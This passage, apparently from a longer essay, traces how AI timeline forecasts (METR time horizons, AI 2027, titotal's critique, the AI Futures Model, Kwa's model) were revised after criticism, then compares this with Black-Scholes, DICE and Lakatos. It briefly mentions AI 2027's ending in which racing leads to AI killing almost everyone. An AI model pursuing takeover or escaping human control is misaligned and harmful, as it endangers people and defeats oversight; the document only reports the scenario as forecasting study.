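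Hobbhahn was right that the fixed rates made the forecast too narrow, but ranges based on the evidence Cotra had would have fixed only part of the problem. The estimates of algorithmic progress she consulted had halving times of 13 to 36 months, which would put the end of the twelve orders of magnitude between 2042 and 2052 if her other growth rates were unchanged. The measured halving time was about eight months, so even the fastest estimate she had would have given a date ten years later than the 2032 in the table. To include faster rates, she would have had to give some probability to values that no study had yet found.

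## 2025 and 2026: the AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model

By 2025 forecasters no longer needed the biological comparisons in Bio Anchors, because they could start from the work that AI systems could already do. The best-known forecast of this kind, AI 2027, described AI taking over programming within two years. It relied on a new measure of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

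### Time horizons

METR published the measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025. Its researchers collected tasks, mostly in software, that took skilled people anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours. They gave these tasks to AI models released since 2019 and fitted a curve for each model showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its curve shows a 50 per cent success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, this was about an hour, and its 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long they take the AI, which usually works much faster.

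Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months in 2024 and early 2025. The faster rate is based on only a few models. Getting from 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.4 doublings, which would finish in the autumn of 2030 at the slower rate and around the end of 2027 at the faster one.

The result also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to check answers, unlike much of the work in an AI company. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later estimated that the 50 per cent horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's set, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies.

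### The scenario, the model and the authors' own dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), on 3 April 2025. The main text is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, China steals its model, and self-improving AI systems become superintelligent within about a year. In one ending, the companies keep racing and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down slightly and keep control, with a good deal of luck.

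Five research supplements accompanied the scenario. One of them forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could match a leading AI company's best programmers at 30 times their speed, with 30 copies for each programmer. Scenario co-author Lifland, his colleague Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch each ran that supplement's model with their own numbers. The dates in the scenario differed from the model's forecasts and from the authors' own beliefs, which also differed from each other.

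| Source of the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| The model, in its two versions | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2027 and 2028 |
| The model with FutureSearch's numbers | Superhuman coder | Median of 2032 |
| Lifland's own view | Superhuman coder | Median of 2030 |
| Lifland's own view | AI as good as top experts at almost everything | Median of 2031 |
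| Kokotajlo's own view | The same broad level of ability | Median of 2028 |

The scenario's date came before the timelines supplement. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the supplement as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, not the calculation that produced the story. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, asked whether the team really expected things to move this fast and answered "Sort of no".

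In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. The median can be later because advanced AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a year or two before it. Choosing the most likely year is legitimate for a story, but the title does not explain that choice.

The scenario spread much further than Cotra's report had. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, 166,000 had watched an interview with two of its authors, and the team had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A video about the scenario later drew millions of views. People also began to compare other forecasts with it. When new evidence on the pace of AI research appeared in November 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described it as several months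 ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. In a discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a LessWrong user placed their own forecast between "Daniel's views" and "Eli's views".

### How the 2025 model worked

The simpler version of the model, time horizon extension, started from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of human work and Lifland's was ten years, because Lifland thought METR's tidy tasks were a poor guide to real ones. The model then calculated how long the horizon would take to reach that length, with a first doubling time of about 4.5 months, and added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast.

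The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to steady doubling, about 20 per cent to slowing growth, and about 40 per cent to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Their main reason for thinking growth might accelerate was that later doublings seem easier. A person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one, whereas going from an hour to a week takes many.

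The model then sped up every path, including the steady one, because better AI should help researchers build the next AI. A final program drew thousands of random combinations of values for most parameters and turned the results into a probability distribution.

The authors preferred the second version, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then extended the time horizon to a lower target and added the authors' estimates of how long further steps would take, such as handling large and messy programs.

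### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, after reading its code and discussing it with the authors. Titotal objected to both its parameters and its structure, citing the accelerating curve as the main example of a structural fault.

If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction α less time, then *n* doublings take

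*T* + *T*(1 − α) + *T*(1 − α)² + … = *T* × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As *n* grows, (1 − α)ⁿ approaches zero, so the total time never exceeds *T*/α. With *T* = 4.5 and α = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times by about the start of 2029, regardless of its length in 2025 or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the forecast's program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI with that horizon could do nothing useful, but the program still gave around mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder. The table shows why, using the two formulas without the boost from AI-assisted research.

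| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Doublings needed | Months with steady doubling | Months if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 | 44.8 |

With steady doubling, the nanosecond start adds more than 13 years. With accelerating doubling, it adds 15 months to the first target and 8 to the second. The median in the Reddit user's test moved to 2035 because the test included steady runs. The early peak came from accelerating runs with a short first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 2.5 months, near the low end of the authors' range, all the doublings together take at most 25 months.

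A finite limit is not necessarily a mistake. The authors thought that AI would eventually do better than people at tasks of any length, and then the horizon has no upper bound. A blogger who otherwise praised the critique replied that nobody had meant the formula to start from nanoseconds, since the argument for acceleration applies only once AI can do fairly long tasks. But the test showed that the starting horizon, which METR had measured, hardly affected the date in the accelerating runs. The date depended heavily on the 10 per cent, which the authors had fixed without giving it a range. At 5 per cent the limit would have been 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would have been 30.

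Titotal's other objections also concerned how the pieces fitted together:

- The speed-up formula, run backwards, implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent.
- The RE-Bench forecast assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, well above the 1.5 that the authors assigned to the best people. A curve fitted without this assumption levelled off almost immediately and never reached 1.5.
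- The simulation did not use the RE-Bench curve anyway. The forecasters had typed in their own dates, and Jurkovic's most likely date was several months earlier than the curve's.
- A graph of time horizons in the scenario, which two of the authors had used to show that new AI models were on track, did not come from the model.

The third point resembles Keepin's finding that several results of the IIASA energy study were inputs that had passed through the models unchanged. Lifland said the curve had informed his and Jurkovic's estimates. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but readers of the supplement could easily have thought the estimates came from the data.

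Titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. Early data therefore cannot show whether growth will accelerate without limit.

### The "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and accepted several corrections. They agreed to replace the graph and to remove an argument for acceleration that titotal had shown supported the opposite conclusion. They also accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. Lifland had already prepared a revised model with a range for the 10 per cent figure and more complicated equations for research progress. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, though it still gave superhuman coders a 25 to 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

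The revised model raised the chance of acceleration at some point to about 90 per cent, but in many runs acceleration began only after the horizon had passed a certain length, rather than at once. The delay was partly a response to the nanosecond test. Titotal saw no more evidence for the delayed curve than for the original. Lifland replied that the case for acceleration is strongest at long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. This argument is plausible but hard to test.

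The disagreement then moved to whether the team should have published such a model. Lifland and Kokotajlo called it the "least bad" one available and challenged critics to build something better. They wanted readers to see where their dates came from, and thought that leaving out important processes because nobody had data on them would also distort the answer. Forrester had similarly challenged critics of his world model in the 1970s to build a better one.

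Some readers thought this defence answered the wrong question. One commented that the intuitions of people with good track records and simple extrapolations of data are both useful evidence, but of different kinds, and that the supplement had presented the first as the second. Another cited the economist Paul Samuelson's repeated forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one as a case where a formal model was worse than none. One of the model's defenders said the authors had formed their view from many arguments and used the calculations only to check that it did not require an absurd break with existing trends.

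Lifland conceded that the supplement did not say prominently enough how many of its parameters were judgements. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer because he feared that people outside his community would then dismiss the forecast entirely. That is a weak reason to omit one, since those readers were the least able to tell judgement from data.

The practical argument was about how to act on the forecast. Titotal had seen people base life decisions on it and advised plans that would work under very different futures. Another writer replied that such plans may not exist in AI policy, where someone who expects advanced AI in three years should do different work from someone who expects it in thirty. The writer also thought that saving less or delaying children were reasonable hedges against a real chance of upheaval. The reply is right about policy work, but it is a reason to estimate the probability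 of early AI, and a model whose accelerating runs converge on one date helps little with that.

In July 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast for AI that matches top experts from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to corrections to the model and to a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By November, his median was 2035.

### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced its model at the end of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new version put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI.

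The new model predicts growth in effective compute, the quantity Bio Anchors had used, and relates it to the time horizon. In the model, AI and human programmers write code, which lets a company run more experiments, though computing power limits how many. The experiments improve AI software, which adds to effective compute. This lengthens the time horizon and lets AI do more of the coding. After AI has automated coding, the model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to estimate how soon AI could run the whole research process.

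The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The team also compared the old and new models' forecasts for the superhuman coder, using Lifland's median parameters. The old model, with accelerating horizons, gave January 2027, and the new one gave December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay (years) |
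|---|---|
| New estimates for the growth of time horizons | 1 |
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 |

The largest change was to the speed-up formula, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had not had time to examine closely when they answered titotal. The old model assumed, without the team noticing, that if AI doubled the effort going into software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the same effort produces smaller gains over time. The old program also incorrectly filled in the speed-ups between 2025 and the superhuman coder. Titotal had found by another route that something was wrong with the formula, but had not identified these causes.

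Adding experiments and diminishing returns changed the model's equations, so at least two of the five years came from addressing a structural weakness. The accelerating horizon stayed, but as a parameter that users could adjust on the public website. It set how much easier or harder each doubling was than the last. Kokotajlo reported that a steady trend would move his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, a steady trend gave 2030. A user who set the same parameter to steady growth on the website got 2042, apparently because other settings differed.

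### Kwa's simpler model

In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found that changing this one alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter well.

His own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It has two equations:

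*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*CS*) − log *E*))

*S* is the efficiency of AI software and *S*′ is how fast it rises. *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their labour counts double when *f* is 50 per cent and 100 times when *f* is 99 per cent. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve between zero and one, so automation rises with effective compute, *CS*, but never reaches 100 per cent. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how steeply the share rises.

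A hand calculation from Kwa's central values gives a date close to his median of 2032. He assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, which together make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. He also assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks. At the midpoints of that range and of his range for *v*, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold before AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks. At 13-fold a year this takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. Kwa's median was later partly because he expected the growth of computing power to slow from 2029.

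This removes the accelerating horizon, and no setting produces an infinite value on a fixed date. Readers can also see what drives the result, which in Kwa's tests was mainly *v* and β. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and called its parameter values educated guesses. He also doubted that anyone could test it on earlier years, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. Titotal's complaint about missing validation therefore still applied.

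Kwa found it reassuring that his much simpler model gave a date close to the AI Futures Model's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he based his model on the AI Futures Model and both extrapolate the same growth in effective compute. It shows that the date does not depend on the AI Futures Model's other 25 parameters, but an error in the shared extrapolation would affect both models.

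### The revisions of 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed much of the delay, moving Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR revised its method and tested new models, they shortened the doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80 per cent horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. Both were parameter changes, but the second was a judgement about what a horizon means, which critics had said nobody knew.

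In August the group accepted that criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because forecasters who disagreed about acceleration got vastly different dates. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

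Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table applies the same calculation to other values he mentioned.

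| Basis of the estimate | Uplift | Doubling time (months) | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median, from August 2026 | 2 | 5 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic staff survey, from April 2026 | 4 | 3.5 | January 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's lower bound, from August 2026 | 1.04 | 5 | Spring 2030 |

The target matters much less than it did with horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, delays the date by less than four months. The current uplift matters more, and the evidence on it was poor. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in April, which the authors thought was probably an overestimate. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Researchers can at least narrow this gap with better experiments, but no experiment could have settled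 how fast doublings will shorten at horizons no AI has reached.

The revenue method links the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on a combined benchmark index, and estimates the revenue at which coding would be fully automated. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. It acknowledged that the authors' existing views might have biased their choice of parameters, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his own parameters. The three methods also share the same forecast of effective compute, so their agreement is mostly a check on the final step.

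### Which revision answered the structural objection

Titotal made two main structural objections. The December 2025 model dealt with most of the objection to the speed-up formula by adding experiments and diminishing returns. The objection to the accelerating curve lasted longer. The December model made the curve an adjustable setting, and the spring revision changed other numbers but not that setting. Kwa dropped the curve completely. The August revision, 14 months after the critique, was the group's own best answer because it gave most of the weight to a method that hardly depends on the curve, though it kept the horizon method as a smaller part of the mixture.

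Titotal's broader objection remained: the data were too sparse to support a model with so many parts. The August model was more complicated than the 2025 model. Its developers thought a realistic forecast had to include every important process, while titotal and Kwa thought each addition needed its own evidence.

### Scoring AI 2027

The scenario was detailed enough to check early. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85 per cent.

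For time horizons, progress was at 66 per cent of the pace of the originally published curve, but at 104 per cent of the pace of a typical model run that reached superhuman coders at the scenario's date. An error in the disputed graph had made AI 2027 appear to forecast faster progress than its model did.

The average also combined measures with very different results. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario, mainly because they now thought it had been smaller in early 2025 than they had assumed. A critic pointed out that this prediction mattered most, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had kept the average up. With more data, the authors raised their estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026, and to between 70 and 90 per cent in August, depending on the measures included. They calculated that at 75 per cent, the Automated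 Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

In November, the measure that had been lagging moved ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders could not check these conclusions because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

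Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given a "superhuman AI researcher" a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Now all the authors expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and they urged an industry-wide pause. Their methods gave these dates:

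| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

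The first method keeps the model's equations and discards the parameter combinations that the new estimate contradicts. Very few combinations had predicted such a speed-up, so the earliest date in the table comes from a small and unusual part of the original forecast. A search for faults in the model itself did not firmly establish why it had been wrong.

The blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether AI had caused the acceleration. In November 2026, a comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's pace of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and that nobody had credited AI assistance for that jump. Anthropic's pace doubled once, about a year later, and Anthropic might have scaled up the same kind of training later. If so, the speed-up is poor evidence that AI is automating research, and discarding model runs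 on that basis would be a mistake. The straight-line forecast of 2027 does not depend on the cause, but it assumes that the faster pace will last.

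## Why objections to structure turn into changes of parameter

The AI Futures Project kept its disputed accelerating curve for months by turning it into a setting that users could adjust. Option traders did something similar after the 1987 stock market crash. Their case is easier to follow because their formula is short and its fit can be checked against market prices every day.

### The volatility smile

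An option is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, on a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such a right is worth. Neuberger (2023), in *The Black-Scholes paper*, simplifies the version for an option to buy:

*C* = *F* N(*d*₁) − *K* N(*d*₂)

*d*₁ = (ln(*F*/*K*) + *V*/2) / √*V*, and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − √*V*

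*C* is the value of the option, *K* is the strike price, and *F* is the price agreed today for delivering the asset on the option's expiry date. N(*d*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. *V* is σ² multiplied by the number of years left, where σ, the volatility, is roughly the size of a typical percentage move in the price over a year. Traders can look up everything except σ. The formula assumes that the price moves in small random steps and that σ stays constant.

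Traders can also run the formula backwards to find the σ that would produce an option's market price, which they call the implied volatility. If the assumptions are right, all options on one asset with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility. In 1986, options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nearly did. Rubinstein (1994) found in *Implied Binomial Trees* that their implied volatility was about 18.5 per cent for strike prices 9 per cent below the index and 17 per cent for those 9 per cent above it.

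On 19 October 1987, futures on the index (contracts to buy it later at a set price) fell 29 per cent. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) cites a calculation that the probability of such a fall was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ under the formula's assumptions. Afterwards investors paid more for protection against another crash, and by 1992 implied volatility ran from about 19 per cent at low strike prices to 12.5 per cent at high ones. Traders kept the formula and entered a different volatility for each strike price. They called the pattern the volatility smile.

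The table applies the 1992 figures to a six-month option with *F* = 100. The middle volatility is simply halfway between the other two.

| Strike price | Volatility entered (%) | Resulting price | Price if volatility were 15.75% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 19 | 10.82 | 10.17 |
| 100 | 15.75 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 109 | 12.5 | 0.81 | 1.46 |

With one volatility, the formula overprices the last option by about 80 per cent. With three, it matches every price, but the volatilities contradict each other because they describe the same index over the same six months. A volatility of 19 per cent implies a 5.5 per cent chance that the index ends below 80, while 12.5 per cent implies a 0.7 per cent chance. The fault is in the formula's structure, which assumes that volatility is constant and prices never jump. Using a different volatility for each option compensates for that fault, much as the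 fitted doubling time compensated for the missing ceiling in the earlier worked example. A Packt textbook repeats Riccardo Rebonato's description of implied volatility as "the wrong number to put in the wrong formula".

Using a different volatility for each strike price can work as well as changing the model. Rubinstein and others built models in which volatility depends on time and on the level of the index, and these could fit all the observed prices exactly. *Implied Volatility Functions*, by Dumas, Fleming and Whaley, tested this approach on S&P 500 options from 1988 to 1993 and found that it predicted prices and limited traders' risk no better than an improvised method that just smoothed the implied volatilities. Separate volatilities are less useful for unusual options whose value depends on the path the price takes. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* (1994) explains that valuing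 those requires knowing how volatility changes along the way, which a list of volatilities by strike price does not provide.

Haug and Taleb (2011), in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, object that a formula with a different volatility for each option is no longer Black and Scholes's. They are right that the practice contradicts the theory. But researchers and traders still convert option prices into implied volatilities to compare them, so the formula remains a reference model even among people who don't believe its assumptions.

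### How the formula changed its market

The formula fitted well in the late 1970s partly because traders used it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, at first differed noticeably from the formula's. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options that were expensive or cheap relative to others on the same stock. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which moved prices towards the formula's. Within a few years the remaining gaps were too small to matter economically.

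The formula's other assumptions also became more realistic. It assumes that trading costs nothing and that anyone can borrow freely to buy shares, which was far from true in 1973. The exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that the formula had ended the charge that options were gambling, which helped the market grow. Regulators let professional dealers borrow the whole cost of the shares they held as protection, provided they held about as many as the formula prescribed.

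MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, calls this "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes. Using a model makes the world more like the model, and the opposite effect is "counterperformativity". MacKenzie doesn't think just any formula could have become true through use. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, people who relied on the formula would have lost money and stopped using it.

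Mixon (2009) gives the formula less credit in *Option markets and implied volatility*. He compared American options from the 1870s with modern ones and found that implied volatility already varied with the strike price a century before the formula existed. The main change was in the general level of prices. For a stock with a volatility of 30 per cent, the implied volatility of a one-month option fell from 54 per cent in the 1870s to 36 per cent on a modern exchange. Mixon thinks the Chicago exchange was the main cause, because the drop came as soon as it opened. The formula and the exchange both appeared in 1973, so comparing prices before and after that year cannot fully separate their effects.

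Performativity lets a reference model survive an objection in an unusual way, by changing what it describes so that the objection is no longer true. DICE cannot change how the atmosphere absorbs heat. In the 2020 epidemic, a model probably moved events away from its own projection, because the Imperial projection of 250,000 deaths under mitigation helped persuade the government to abandon that policy.

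### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation for why critics and modellers change a parameter is that it takes less work than changing the structure. No record exists for these fields of how long each kind of repair took or how many people it needed, but some examples fit. Rubinstein ranked the ways in which the formula's assumptions could fail by how hard they were to fix. In the easiest case, which his own paper dealt with, volatility depends only on time and the current price, and the argument behind the formula still holds. If prices jump, the argument fails, and the modeller needs a theory of investors' preferences or must bring other assets into the calculation. If trading is expensive, the model usually gives only a range within which the price should lie.

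There is a similar contrast in climate economics. Anyone can change the discount rate in DICE in a minute, and other users can see what changed. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, by Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), which presented a new model, had 24 authors from institutions including the EPA and the University of California, Berkeley.

Academic journals may also reward papers that change one thing at a time. Econlib quotes the economist Olivier Blanchard, who said that macroeconomics articles follow "strict, haiku-like, rules" by starting from a standard model, adding one twist and working out the consequences. Equitable Growth's *There Is an Old Joke About Economists, Keys, and Lampposts* quotes another article in which he recommends building such models around an agreed core. To show that journals cause this pattern, someone would need to compare the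 papers that editors accept with those they reject.

Most of the 147 studies that Moore and colleagues examined changed the structure of DICE, one or two features at a time. Journals published those changes, but few later studies combined them. This suggests that one twist per paper can explain why the standard version stays standard, but not why a structural objection becomes a change of parameter. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, also found that a fairly small network of authors dominates this literature and that publication and citation bias may have raised its estimates. If journals had simply protected Nordhaus's figure, the bias should have lowered the estimates.

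Public models with adjustable settings could lead readers to question parameters rather than structure, because parameters are what they can change. An experiment could test this by giving some readers a model with sliders and others only its equations, then counting each group's structural objections. Nobody appears to have run one, and the AI cases are mixed. Kokotajlo discussed Bio Anchors by telling people which of its numbers he would change. But the Reddit user who entered a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds exposed a structural fault by changing a parameter, and so did Kwa when he found that one setting could move a forecast by 21 years.

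Users often need a number, which puts a critic without one at a disadvantage. A trader has to quote a price immediately, and the judge in the 2014 Colorado coal case faulted officials for ignoring an available figure. Weitzman's case fits this pattern, since other modellers adopted his steeper damage function but could do little with his claim that nobody knows the right probability distribution. But a rival number is neither necessary nor sufficient for an objection to succeed. The AI 2027 team changed its model in response to titotal, who offered no rival forecast, while DICE-2023 left out the effects of damage to growth even though Dietz and Stern had calculated them.

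Users may also have good reasons to ignore a critic. In the late 1980s Neuberger told a class of practitioners that it was illogical to use the Black-Scholes formula for options on bonds, because the formula assumes constant interest rates and bond prices move when rates change. The practitioners kept using it. He later realised that he had been mistaken, because the formula does not need that assumption if it uses prices for future delivery, as in the version above.

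Finally, a modeller can add a structural objection to the model as an optional term. The critic then has nothing left to demand, even though the default forecast may not change. The experts whom Moore and colleagues surveyed wanted each of nine structural features in more than half of estimates of the social cost of carbon, but each appeared in less than a quarter of the published ones. This is the best evidence for any of these explanations, though the same pattern could arise because every extra feature needs data and makes the model harder to run.

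### Kuhn, Lakatos and when adjusting a model is reasonable

These explanations attribute the habit to incentives, but it may also come from how scientists learn. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn is famous for the word "paradigm", which most people take to mean all the beliefs and methods a field shares. He considered another of its meanings deeper, the exemplar, which is a solved problem that a field accepts as a success and imitates when it tackles new ones.

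MacKenzie shows how much an exemplar mattered to Black and Scholes. They approached options through the Capital Asset Pricing Model, which relates a stock's return to its risk. Edward Thorp had more mathematical training than they did, had traded options for years, and had reached a very similar formula, but he had little interest in that model. He also had reason to doubt the central step in their argument, that a fully hedged portfolio can earn no more than a safe loan, because his own portfolios regularly earned much more.

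The Black-Scholes argument then became an exemplar itself, and economists used its method to value many other contracts. Someone trained on exemplars is likely to see a misfit as a puzzle to solve with the same method. Kuhn's idea suggests that a community will answer the objections it can restate as puzzles within its model and neglect the rest. This matches the treatment of Weitzman's objection, but exemplars do not limit people to changing parameters, since ENTICE and the other variants of DICE imitated its approach but changed its equations.

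The philosopher Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, was more interested in whether such loyalty is reasonable. He described a research programme as a hard core of ideas that its members agree not to question, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they may adjust. When a prediction fails, they change the belt. This is logically permissible because a theory is always tested together with other assumptions. In finance, as MacKenzie explains, economists who tested whether markets were efficient usually had to assume the Capital Asset Pricing Model as well, so when the results looked wrong, they could blame either the model or the assumption that markets were efficient.

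Lakatos thought these adjustments were rational as long as they led to new predictions and some of those came true. He called such a programme progressive, and one whose adjustments only accommodate the latest failure degenerating. In the early 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet. This looked just as sensible in advance, but nobody ever found the planet, and Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

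Economists can also defend a model with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that they should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. This view became so widely accepted at the University of Chicago that the finance theorist Merton Miller told MacKenzie, "Of course you don't worry about the assumptions." Paul Samuelson thought Friedman went too far, because an inaccurate assumption is still a fault even if every theory has some. A community that accepts Friedman's view without reservation can dismiss most structural objections before considering them.

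Both defences need predictions that somebody can check. The volatility smile meets this requirement modestly well, because Dumas and colleagues could test the smoothed volatilities on later prices, but it predicted nothing surprising. Raising R₀ in CovidSim reproduced the first wave only after it had happened. The social cost of carbon meets the requirement least well because nobody will ever observe it, and Lakatos's test can apply only to parts of DICE, such as its temperature projections.

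The AI Futures Project is in a better position than the climate economists because it can test its model within months. In November 2026 it discarded the runs that had not predicted the faster pace of AI research. It made this adjustment after a failure, but the remaining runs predict a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027.

### What became of the objections

The table lists the main structural objections in the earlier cases and what became of each. "Parameter" means that modellers expressed the objection as a number in the existing equations, "module" means that they added or replaced part of the model, and "replacement" means that a different model or method took over. Some of the classifications are debatable.

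| Model | Objection | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes | Volatility is not constant | Parameter | Traders entered one volatility per strike price |
| World3 | No prices to encourage substitution | Set aside | Later editions barely changed the model |
| World3 | Global averages hide regional differences | Replacement | Mesarovic and Pestel modelled separate regions |
| IIASA study | Switches technology for the slightest advantage | Set aside | Its leaders called this a well-known feature |
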